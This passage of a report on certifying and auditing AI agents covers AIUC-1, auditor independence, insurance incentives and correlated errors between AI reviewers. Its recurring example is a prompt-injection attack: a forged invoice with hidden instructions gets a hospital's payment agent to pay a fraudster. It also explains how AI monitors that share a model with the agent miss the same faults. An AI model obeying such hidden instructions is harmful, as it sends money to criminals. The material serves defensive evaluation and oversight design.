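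A similar division would suit the invoice agent, but the shared part would have to cover more than FedRAMP does. FedRAMP assesses information security, so a hospital couldn't learn from a certificate how often the agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice. A pooled review could test that once for all 400 buyers. Each hospital would still have to check whether its own "accounts clerk" role can edit bank details.

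## How does independent certification of an agent work?

AIUC-1 is a certification standard written for AI agents. An outside firm audits the seller's safeguards, and testers attack the agent before certification and every quarter afterwards. This gives a buyer better evidence about an agent's behaviour than older certificates do. Unlike a FedRAMP certificate, for example, an AIUC-1 certificate might show the hospital whether its invoice agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice. However, the evidence covers one agent in a set-up the seller chose, and the company that issues the certificate also wrote the standard and sells insurance for agents.

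That company is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched the standard in 2025. It had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

### What the standard requires

AIUC reproduced the July 2026 release of the standard in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The reproduced text has 51 requirements in six areas.

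| Area | Requirements | Example that matters for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep each customer's data separate |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test resistance to prompt injection every quarter |
| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before release |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict the agent to approved tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs, and plan for errors that cost customers money |
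| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent in cyberattacks |

Each requirement breaks down into controls, which are specific things the seller does. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for consulting on the standard, there are 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones.

The controls on tools are the most relevant to payments. A seller should limit the agent to approved functions, check the details of each call before it runs, cap the number or value of transactions, and record every call. For the invoice agent, checking the details could mean comparing the account number in a payment with the supplier's record.

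Under AIUC-1, human approval for sensitive actions is optional. So are the requirements to have a system that flags risky outputs for human review and to let users pause or stop the agent. A certified invoice agent could therefore pay suppliers without anyone confirming the payments. Salesforce is stricter on this point, requiring an agent to ask before it changes a customer's data. Flexibility can make sense, since an agent that only answers questions about invoices doesn't need a payment approval step, but the hospital has to ask which optional safeguards the seller adopted.

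Two other optional controls are scanning skills for hidden instructions and watching for unauthorised changes to a connector's tools after approval. Open registries have already had both problems.

### From scoping to certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process from an audit firm's point of view. The seller first chooses which agent to submit. Schellman suggests starting with the riskiest, such as one that acts with little supervision or handles sensitive data. AIUC's staff then compare the seller's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and help the seller fix what is missing. Next, AIUC tests the agent by attacking it. The audit firm then examines the evidence and judges whether the seller meets the standard. Finally, AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

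Schellman expects this to take most organisations four to eight weeks. Fin, whose customer service agent is certified, estimates four to ten weeks in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification*. The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months.

The tests cover prompt injection, data leaks, invented facts, harmful outputs and tool misuse. Testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its job. An agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before it gets a certificate, according to Sensiba, another audit firm. A tester might send the invoice agent a bill with hidden instructions, then check whether the agent calls the payment tool.

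The requirements for these tests set how often they happen and what the seller must record, but they give no success rate that attacks must stay below. Even a perfect score leaves some risk. As with the hospital's test invoices, 3,000 failed attacks of one kind would still leave room for a success rate of up to one in 1,000, and a fraudster can keep trying. At a success rate of exactly one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts works is

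$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The fraudster may also invent an attack that the testers never thought of. The hospital would still need its own daily payment limit.

A buyer also needs to know what kind of attacks the testers used. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that even rigorous evaluations can offer little insight when the reports are selective or leave out context. A result of "no successful attacks" is much more reassuring if the testers hid instructions in invoices than if they only typed rude messages into a chat window.

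AIUC updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new attacks and incidents, so two agents with the same badge may have met different versions of it. Some changes are only editorial. In early 2026, for example, AIUC merged two requirements into others that overlapped with them.

Certificate holders include the accounting software company BlackLine, Fin and the image-generation company Recraft, which announced its certificate in December 2025. Schellman was the first authorised auditor. The others are Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind, Sensiba and BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification. New audit firms start with provisional accreditation while they carry out an audit under observation. Sensiba completed this step and announced full accreditation on 4 November 2026.

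### One company in six roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps sellers close gaps, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. The audit firms do less. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, offers only the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers the seller's governance, policies, processes and controls. A hospital that trusted an agent because of BSI's name would be relying on AIUC for the test it cares about most, which is whether a forged invoice can fool the agent.

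In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most important concern about the scheme. He cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. When AIUC tests a safeguard it advised a seller on, a failure reflects badly on its advice, and AIUC may also lose an insurance customer. Zeltser compares the scheme to credit rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

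AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a serious argument, and the insurance does set AIUC apart from an ordinary auditor, who collects a fee and doesn't pay the buyer's losses. But the strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC insures.

In the invented example of the $50,000 review, AIUC would have to cover at least a third of the $5 million loss, or about $1.7 million, for the review to pay for itself. If the policy were capped at $1 million, the review would save AIUC only $30,000 in expected claims. AIUC would have even less incentive to pay for the review if it passed part of the risk to other insurers.

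Sellers can also get certified without buying the insurance. *New Framework Support* (2026), an announcement from the compliance software company Drata, says the insurance "can be paired with" the standard. If an uninsured agent caused a loss, AIUC would suffer only damage to its reputation. A hospital persuaded by the founders' argument should therefore ask whether the agent is insured and for how much.

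Neely argues that the insurance premium serves as the audit. A premium could be more informative than a badge because it can distinguish a barely acceptable agent from a very safe one. This would work only if AIUC based the premium on its test results and buyers could see the price.

Sellers also choose their auditors. Zeltser worries that firms competing for repeat business will promise a quick and easy audit, as some have done with SOC 2. Schellman says it only assesses and never advises. Sensiba describes sellers working with the auditor throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps, which sounds closer to advice.

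AIUC acknowledges some of these problems. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warned that relying on a few testers or methods could give many institutions false confidence at once.

Moving some of the roles to other organisations could reduce the conflict. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues for separate boards to set the standards for auditing AI. Outside contributors such as Stanford, MIT and the research organisation MITRE do help AIUC write its standard, but their advice on the text isn't a check on how AIUC tests a paying customer.

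In October 2026, AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2 (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The AICPA brings long experience of regulating auditors, but the offering would address Zeltser's concern more fully if someone other than AIUC also supervised the technical tests.

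### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and the STAR registry

The hospital is more likely to meet a seller with one of the older certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in late 2023, covers an organisation's system for managing AI. It requires policies, people with defined responsibilities and a process for finding and handling risks. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* explains that the company defines the scope of its own audit. Sensiba also notes that the standard doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, so a seller could run an excellent management system and still produce an agent that pays forged invoices.

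The arrangements for supervising auditors are stronger, however. Separate bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom, accredit the certifiers. Since July 2025, certifiers have also had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, it adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. ICAEW, a British accountants' body, says the new standard covers auditors' skills, independence and confidentiality.

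ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids a certifier from advising clients on the management system it certifies. AIUC helps a seller close gaps and then issues the certificate, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule like that. The hospital therefore has to choose between a scheme that separates these roles better and one that tests what it wants to know, unless the seller holds both certificates. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both.

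A SOC 2 audit produces a report with an accountant's opinion rather than a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Every report covers security, and sellers can add other subjects, such as processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Processing integrity would be the most useful addition for an invoice agent, but the auditor would still examine the seller's controls, not test whether the agent can be tricked.

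The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry is a public list where cloud and AI companies publish information about their security and privacy controls. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that listed companies with an AIUC-1 certificate could add an AIUC-1 mark to their listings. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The mark saves the hospital some searching, but adding it involves no new test of the agent. The alliance also contributes to the AIUC-1 standard, so its support for the mark isn't wholly independent.

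| Scheme | What it covers | Who oversees the auditors | What the hospital would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One agent and the safeguards around it | AIUC, which also runs the technical tests | How the agent held up against attacks, and whether its tools have limits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The seller's management of AI | Separate accreditation bodies | Whether someone at the seller is responsible for the agent's risks |
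| SOC 2 | The seller's controls | AICPA and regulators of accountants | How well the seller protects the hospital's invoices and bank details |
| STAR registry | Information that the seller has published | Depends on the certificate | Where to find the seller's certificates and security answers |

### Other versions, permissions and combinations

BlackLine's certificate covers the product most similar to what the hospital is buying. In November 2026, the company said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A platform can contain many agents, so a hospital buying from BlackLine would need to know whether the agent that handles its invoices was tested.

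Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as an agent and which agents to certify. The seller also chooses which tools, data flows and operating conditions the audit covers. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools and model versions were audited, and to be wary if the report mentions only "the agent".

A certificate can also go out of date when the product changes. If the seller changed the AI model the day after a quarterly test, the hospital might use an untested version for three months. Zeltser therefore suggests asking for the latest retest as well as the yearly audit, though even that retest is of little use if the seller has changed the model since.

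AIUC's submission lists many changes that should lead a financial institution to reassess an agent, such as changes to its model, instructions, tools, permissions, payment authority and approval thresholds. AIUC recommends retesting only the affected parts if the institution can show that the rest haven't changed. That would be much cheaper than a full review, but several of these changes happen inside the buyer's own systems. If the hospital raised the payment limit from $2,000 to $20,000, the seller and the auditor might never know.

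Testers can't try every set-up in advance. Ten permissions that a buyer can turn on or off separately allow 1,024 combinations, even before anyone sets a payment limit. AIUC says that a provider's certificate doesn't show that an agent is properly configured for a particular institution, which has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines for organisations that use AI cover some of the hospital's side. They call for an independent assessment at least once a year that includes outside AI services, with safeguards to stop the people who run the AI from controlling the result.

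Combinations of agents are even harder to cover, because a marketplace with 1,000 agents contains 499,500 possible pairs. AIUC-1 calls for sellers to secure connections between agents, for instance by having each agent verify the other's identity. An identity check would stop a criminal's software from impersonating the hospital's purchasing agent. It wouldn't help if a fraudster tricked the real agent into creating a false order, because that agent's identity would still be genuine.

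### Do certified agents cause fewer incidents?

There is no published evidence yet that certification helps. The standard is new, and no study has compared the records of certified and uncertified agents. Some benefit is plausible, because a seller that learns its agent obeys hidden instructions can fix the problem before a customer loses money. But certification could also do harm if a hospital trusted the certificate and skipped its own tests. Manheim and colleagues warn that current approaches to auditing AI can be harmful as well as insufficient.

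A simple comparison of incident rates between certified and uncertified agents could mislead, since careful sellers are probably more likely to seek a certificate. It would also require many agents. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would need about 2,300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year, at the usual 5% significance level.

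AIUC could provide weaker but quicker evidence by reporting, from its own records, how many agents fail their first test, how many of those pass after repairs, and how many fail a later retest. If many fail at first but few fail later, that would suggest the process makes agents more resistant to the attacks AIUC uses, though not necessarily to others.

### Certificates in marketplaces

The Salesforce, Microsoft, Google and AWS listing rules described earlier don't require an AIUC-1 certificate. Microsoft has its own certification badge, and AWS's Vendor Insights can show buyers a seller's audit reports. Cabahu sells its consulting through AWS Marketplace, but this shows only that AWS allows the listing. The STAR registry displays the AIUC-1 mark, but buyers can't install agents from it.

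Some marketplace operators are nevertheless involved with the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance names Google Cloud as one of the standard's technical contributors, and Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, lists Salesforce as a member. These operators could start displaying the certificate without requiring it, which would reward certified sellers without excluding small companies that couldn't afford certification. To be useful to the hospital, the listing would have to show which version was tested, with which tools and when, next to the version now on sale.

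## Can an auditor paid by the seller be trusted?

An auditor that the seller chooses and pays has good reason to be lenient. In the strongest experiment on this problem, such auditors often reported false results. They became far more honest when someone else chose them, paid them and checked their work. A certificate paid for by the invoice agent's seller can still be useful, but the hospital needs to know who picked the auditor.

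### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Suppose one audit firm fails three in ten of the agents it examines and another fails one in twenty. A seller that needs a certificate to close a sale will probably choose the second firm. The first will lose clients until it relaxes its standards or leaves the market. This can happen without bribery, even if the lenient auditors believe they are being fair.

Having a choice helps the seller even if every auditor is honest. Say that each auditor has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous agent by mistake, independently of the others. A seller that can try three auditors and publish only a favourable report gets its certificate with probability

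$$1-(1-0.2)^3 \approx 49\%.$$

An auditor also has a reputation to protect, since approval from a firm known for passing bad agents is worth little. But that restrains an auditor only if buyers hear about the harm an agent caused and connect it to the firm that signed the report, which could take years.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the original rules, the factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile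 plant cost about $800 to carry out, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, with four changes:

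- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

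The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors had apparently made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

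Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where they had the new terms, so the new system probably didn't just attract more honest firms. It didn't end false reporting, though, since auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

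The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, gives as 28%. The exact size is uncertain, because the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are given less weight. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports probably affected the worst polluters most because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

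Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus mattered. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if there were no repeat readings, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors weren't assigned at random.

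Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, polluting plants still pay for their own audits, but software now picks the auditor and the fee is fixed.

India's national audit rules of 2025 copy only part of this. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that auditors will be assigned at random and may not have ties to the projects they audit. But according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), companies can also hire auditors for their own compliance work, and the rules leave payment to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that the audit reports don't have to be public either.

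### What would carry over to agents

Random assignment would be easy to copy. AIUC has seven authorised audit firms and could draw one at random for each seller. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit audits of agents, because the auditor has to understand the agent's tools and the data that passes through them.

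A flat fee would be harder to set for agent audits than for pollution audits. Pollution auditors take much the same readings at every plant, but one agent may only read invoices while another directs dozens of sub-agents. If both audits paid the same, a firm that drew the complicated agent would lose money by examining it properly. The fee could instead rise with the number of tools an agent can use and the permissions it needs.

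Repeat checks might be cheaper for agents than for factories. A second team could run the same 1,000 hostile invoices overnight on a saved copy of the agent. If the auditor had reported no successful attacks and the second team found 30, chance couldn't plausibly explain the difference. Both teams would have to test the same version of the agent with the same AI model, because an update to either could also change the result.

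It is less clear what an accuracy bonus should reward. Gujarat's engineers could measure particulates against a fixed limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but no accepted method measures all the ways to fool an agent. An auditor paid to match the second team's results would have little reason to invent new attacks. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could help, in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. For an invoice agent, the overseer could remove the payment limit from the copy it sends to the auditor.

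The biggest difference is that Gujarat's audits were compulsory. A plant that didn't file a report risked closure, but about 30% of the plants in the experiment still filed none in a given year. AIUC-1 is voluntary, so a seller that disliked its assigned auditor could drop out or get a different certificate. Random assignment would work much better if marketplace operators or large buyers required the certificate.

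### Who applies for a voluntary certificate?

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged them up to $7,999 a year to certify their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used data on about half a million popular websites to check whether those with the seal were more trustworthy. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. Its software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

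SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Certified sites still did worse when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms.

A seal should make visitors more confident only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones:

$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy}).$$

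Edelman found the seal on 0.17% of good sites and 0.38% of bad ones, so a bad site was more than twice as likely to have it.

Economists call this adverse selection: an offer disproportionately attracts the people it suits least. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that sends its users hundreds of junk emails may gain a lot. If the certifier relies mainly on applicants' own answers, a dishonest applicant can pass as easily as an honest one. The problem also grew over time. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 as untrustworthy, but it gave that rating to 3.4% of the 1,554 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members made the seal worth having, and that others then took advantage of it.

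TRUSTe rarely punished its members. It revoked two certificates in its first ten years, and it required no changes from members in response to the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the finding, saying that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants didn't earn the seal, and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified. But a certifier can turn away many untrustworthy applicants and still approve a group that is less trustworthy than average. Suppose that 12 of every 100 applicants fail and all 12 are untrustworthy. If 5.4% of the 88 that pass are also untrustworthy, then about 17 of the original 100 were untrustworthy, which is about seven times the rate among sites without the seal.

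TRUSTe could fairly object that SiteAdvisor measured something else. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy, and a site could follow them while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. Visitors probably thought the seal meant more than it did. A hospital could make the same mistake by taking a SOC 2 report to mean that the invoice agent pays the right suppliers.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better, although it also charged the sites it certified. SiteAdvisor rated only three of its 287 sites (1%) untrustworthy. People in the industry told Edelman this was because BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail. But the evidence for its advantage is weak. The difference from uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, certified sites were estimated to be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The certification process was slow, and BBBOnLine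 later closed the programme to new applicants.

The sellers who apply for AIUC-1 may therefore not be the careful ones. An unknown seller gains more from a badge than a famous one does, and a seller whose agent would do badly in a hospital's own tests may want a certificate to show instead. AIUC-1 should be harder to get than TRUSTe's seal was, because testers attack the agent. An outside group could use Edelman's method to check whether certified agents handle attacks better, by running the same hostile invoices through certified and uncertified agents.

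### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the borrowers and one by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. After the 2008 financial crisis, members of the US Congress proposed that the financial regulator assign the agencies, much as Gujarat later did with auditors, but the proposal was not adopted, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC fine no panacea for ratings risk*.

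Investors don't always want strict ratings either. A higher rating can let an insurer hold less capital against a bond, so both the borrower and the insurer may welcome it. Bloomberg Law's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports research finding that privately issued ratings systematically understate risk. These ratings covered 12.2% of US insurers' bond portfolios in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2018, according to Private Equity Wire. The rating agency KBRA disputes the conclusion, saying the evidence shows only "pockets of regulatory sensitivity". Since January 2026, US insurance regulators have been able to challenge such ratings (Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*).

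A hospital can have a similar motive. If its finance department wants the invoice agent quickly and its IT department will accept any recognised certificate, the finance department may prefer the certificate that is easiest to get.

### Safeguards for independence

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose safeguards for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Most of them would suit agent sellers too:

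- Auditors disclose their financial and advisory ties to the companies they audit.
- Standard contract terms set a minimum level of access, independence and reporting, so that a company can't get an easier audit by switching firms.
- People wait for a cooling-off period before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits, in either direction.
- Audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%.

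They also say that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, but they don't think that is enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

Gujarat's experience suggests that the milder measures may have limited effect. Its auditors already had to rotate between clients and risked disqualification, yet many still filed false reports. Disclosing a conflict of interest to the hospital doesn't remove it. Standard terms could do more, especially if they required sellers to disclose every audit they had started, so that a seller couldn't try three auditors and hide two failed audits.

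Brundage and colleagues also recommend an independent body to inspect auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. This body could adopt the repeat checks used in Gujarat by having a second firm redo some audits with the same access as the first.

People whom the seller doesn't pay are another safeguard. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that academics, journalists and campaigners found some of the most serious known faults in AI systems. For years, the US standards institute NIST regularly tested facial recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers drew attention to the problem, it emerged that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

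Such outsiders need access and legal protection. In the other industries that Raji and colleagues surveyed, every audit system gave auditors some way to see confidential information, but outsiders who study AI have struggled to get such access. A researcher who sent forged invoices to a seller's agent might break the terms of service and lose the account or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect researchers from both as long as they test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Companies can promise this in their own terms without waiting for a law.

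A marketplace operator could go further and require every seller to provide a test copy of its agent, with invented suppliers and no real money. But independent researchers would probably focus on popular agents, so an obscure invoice agent would still need a paid auditor.

### Four possible payers

The payer's interests affect which faults an auditor has reason to look for.

| Payer | What it wants the auditor to find | What it may prefer to overlook |
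|---|---|---|
| Seller | Cheap repairs that help it pass | Faults that would delay a sale |
| Marketplace operator | Faults that could cause a scandal | Faults in its own agents or in ones that earn it a lot |
| Pool of buyers | Faults that could harm its members | Faults in an agent that members already depend on |
| Insurer | Faults that could lead to claims | Faults whose costs the policy doesn't cover |

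Sellers want to know about serious faults, because a disaster could ruin them. Their interests differ from the hospital's mainly when the results become public. A seller can therefore sensibly hire its own testers to find faults to fix, as long as a different firm does the certification audit.

A marketplace operator competes with some sellers, so if Google paid the auditors of a rival's agent, the rival might suspect them of being too strict. Buyers' interests are closest to those of the people a bad payment would hurt, but each buyer would like the others to pay for the audit.

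Who pays for the audit probably matters less than who controls it. Sellers could pay a fixed charge into a fund, and an organisation that answers to buyers could assign the auditors and order repeat checks. Sellers would then pay for audits, as Gujarat's factories still do, but could not reward a lenient auditor.

### Does paying for losses make an insurer honest?

AIUC's founders say that insuring agents gives the company a reason to be strict. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for insurers in general, calling them "natural principals for auditing services", meaning well suited to commission audits. But their paper recommends no particular way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence about the alternatives. Two of its many co-authors work for AIUC.

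The argument works best for losses that are common enough to price and that the insurer would have to pay in full. Wrong payments by an invoice agent could come close to meeting both conditions. But an insurer that discovers a fault doesn't have to get it fixed. It can raise the premium or refuse to sell the policy, and the hospital may never hear why.

A cap on the policy weakens the incentive, but how much depends on whether losses come separately or all at once. Suppose again that a $50,000 review cuts each hospital's chance of a $5 million loss from 4% to 1%, and that one policy covers all 40 hospitals using the agent. The table shows how much the review would save the insurer in expected claims.

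| Policy | Losses occur independently | One fault hits all 40 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $6 million | $6 million |
| Cap of $1 million in total | $474,000 | $30,000 |

If the hospitals' losses are independent, the capped insurer pays $1 million when at least one hospital has a loss. The review cuts the chance of that from about 80% to 33%, so it is well worth $50,000 to the insurer. If a single fault would hit every hospital, the review cuts the chance of a $1 million claim only from 4% to 1%. That would save the insurer an average of $30,000, less than the review's price, so the insurer would skip it even though it would save the hospitals and insurer together an average of $6 million. Shared faults are a realistic risk because all 40 hospitals run the same agent, and one bad update could reach them all on the same day.

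Exclusions can remove an insurer's incentive to test for some kinds of harm. If the policy doesn't cover fraud by outsiders, the insurer gains nothing from testing whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in a forged invoice, however high the cap. It would still want to know whether the agent pays genuine invoices twice. The insurer also has no reason to test for harm that never becomes a claim, such as a patient's distress when dialysis fluid arrives late.

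Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others have started to offer cover designed for AI. They urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from leading AI companies. A hospital could ask the same of the invoice agent's seller. It should find out whether the cap applies to each customer or is shared by all of them, and whether the policy covers payments to a fraudster. If all customers share a $1 million cap and the policy excludes fraud, the fact that an insurer paid for the audit gives the hospital little reason to trust it more.

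## What if the auditor relies on the same AI as the agent?

An auditor who is independent of the seller can still miss the same faults as the seller's agent. Audit teams have begun to use their own AI agents to check records and test controls. If the hospital's invoice agent and the auditor's agent run on the same model, a forged invoice that gets past one may well get past the other, and the auditor will report that nothing is wrong.

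*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem, 2026) grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Professional codes for auditors deal mainly with control, which includes who pays the auditor.

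### When two checks miss the same fault

Suppose the invoice agent and the auditor's AI each miss 10% of forged invoices. If their misses are unrelated, the auditor's AI misses 10% of the forgeries that got past the agent, so 1% of all forgeries get past both. If they always miss the same forgeries, the audit catches none of the ones the agent missed, and 10% get past both.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. Let $p$ be the miss rate of each and $r$ the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The covariance of two yes-or-no events is the chance that both happen minus the product of their separate chances. It also equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, which here are both $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. So

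$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

If the miss rates differ, the chance that both miss is $p_A p_B + r\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$. If both miss rates are $p = 0.10$, that chance is 1% at $r = 0$, 5.5% at $r = 0.5$ and 10% at $r = 1$. The auditor then catches a share $(1-p)(1-r)$ of the agent's misses, which is 90%, 45% and 0% at the same values of $r$.

Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. A formula from survey statistics converts $n$ reviewers with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

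$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

At $r = 0.5$, even a thousand reviewers are worth no more than two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine AI models from seven model families were. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

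All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Some of the items were ambiguous, and an "error" meant only that a model disagreed with most people. But Kohli found that differences in item difficulty explained little of the models' shortfall in independence, and human annotators scored 5.79 on the same measure.

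Instead of relying on a majority vote, a hospital could stop a payment if any one of several reviewers objects. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five models look for mistakes in tests of AI agents. The best single model found 13 of 24 known problems, while the five together found 20. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from three companies had different blind spots and together found every planted defect. However, acting on any single objection also leads to more false alarms.

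How much extra reviewers help depends on why they miss the same faults, which can't be determined by comparing only two reviewers. Ghanem gives an example, prompted by Taiko Toeda's replication of the study, in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation is about 0.44, so two reviewers both miss 4.9%. With nine reviewers, all nine miss 4.6% if the overlap comes from certain faults that every reviewer misses, but only 0.9% if it comes from faults varying in difficulty. A hidden instruction that works on every copy of a model would be closer to the first case, and blurry scans of invoices would be closer to the second.

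### Does a model from another company help?

A different company's model usually makes somewhat different mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. In one test, which read the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If the agent and the auditor each missed 10% of forgeries, that change would mean the auditor caught 67% of the forgeries the agent missed, up from 58%.

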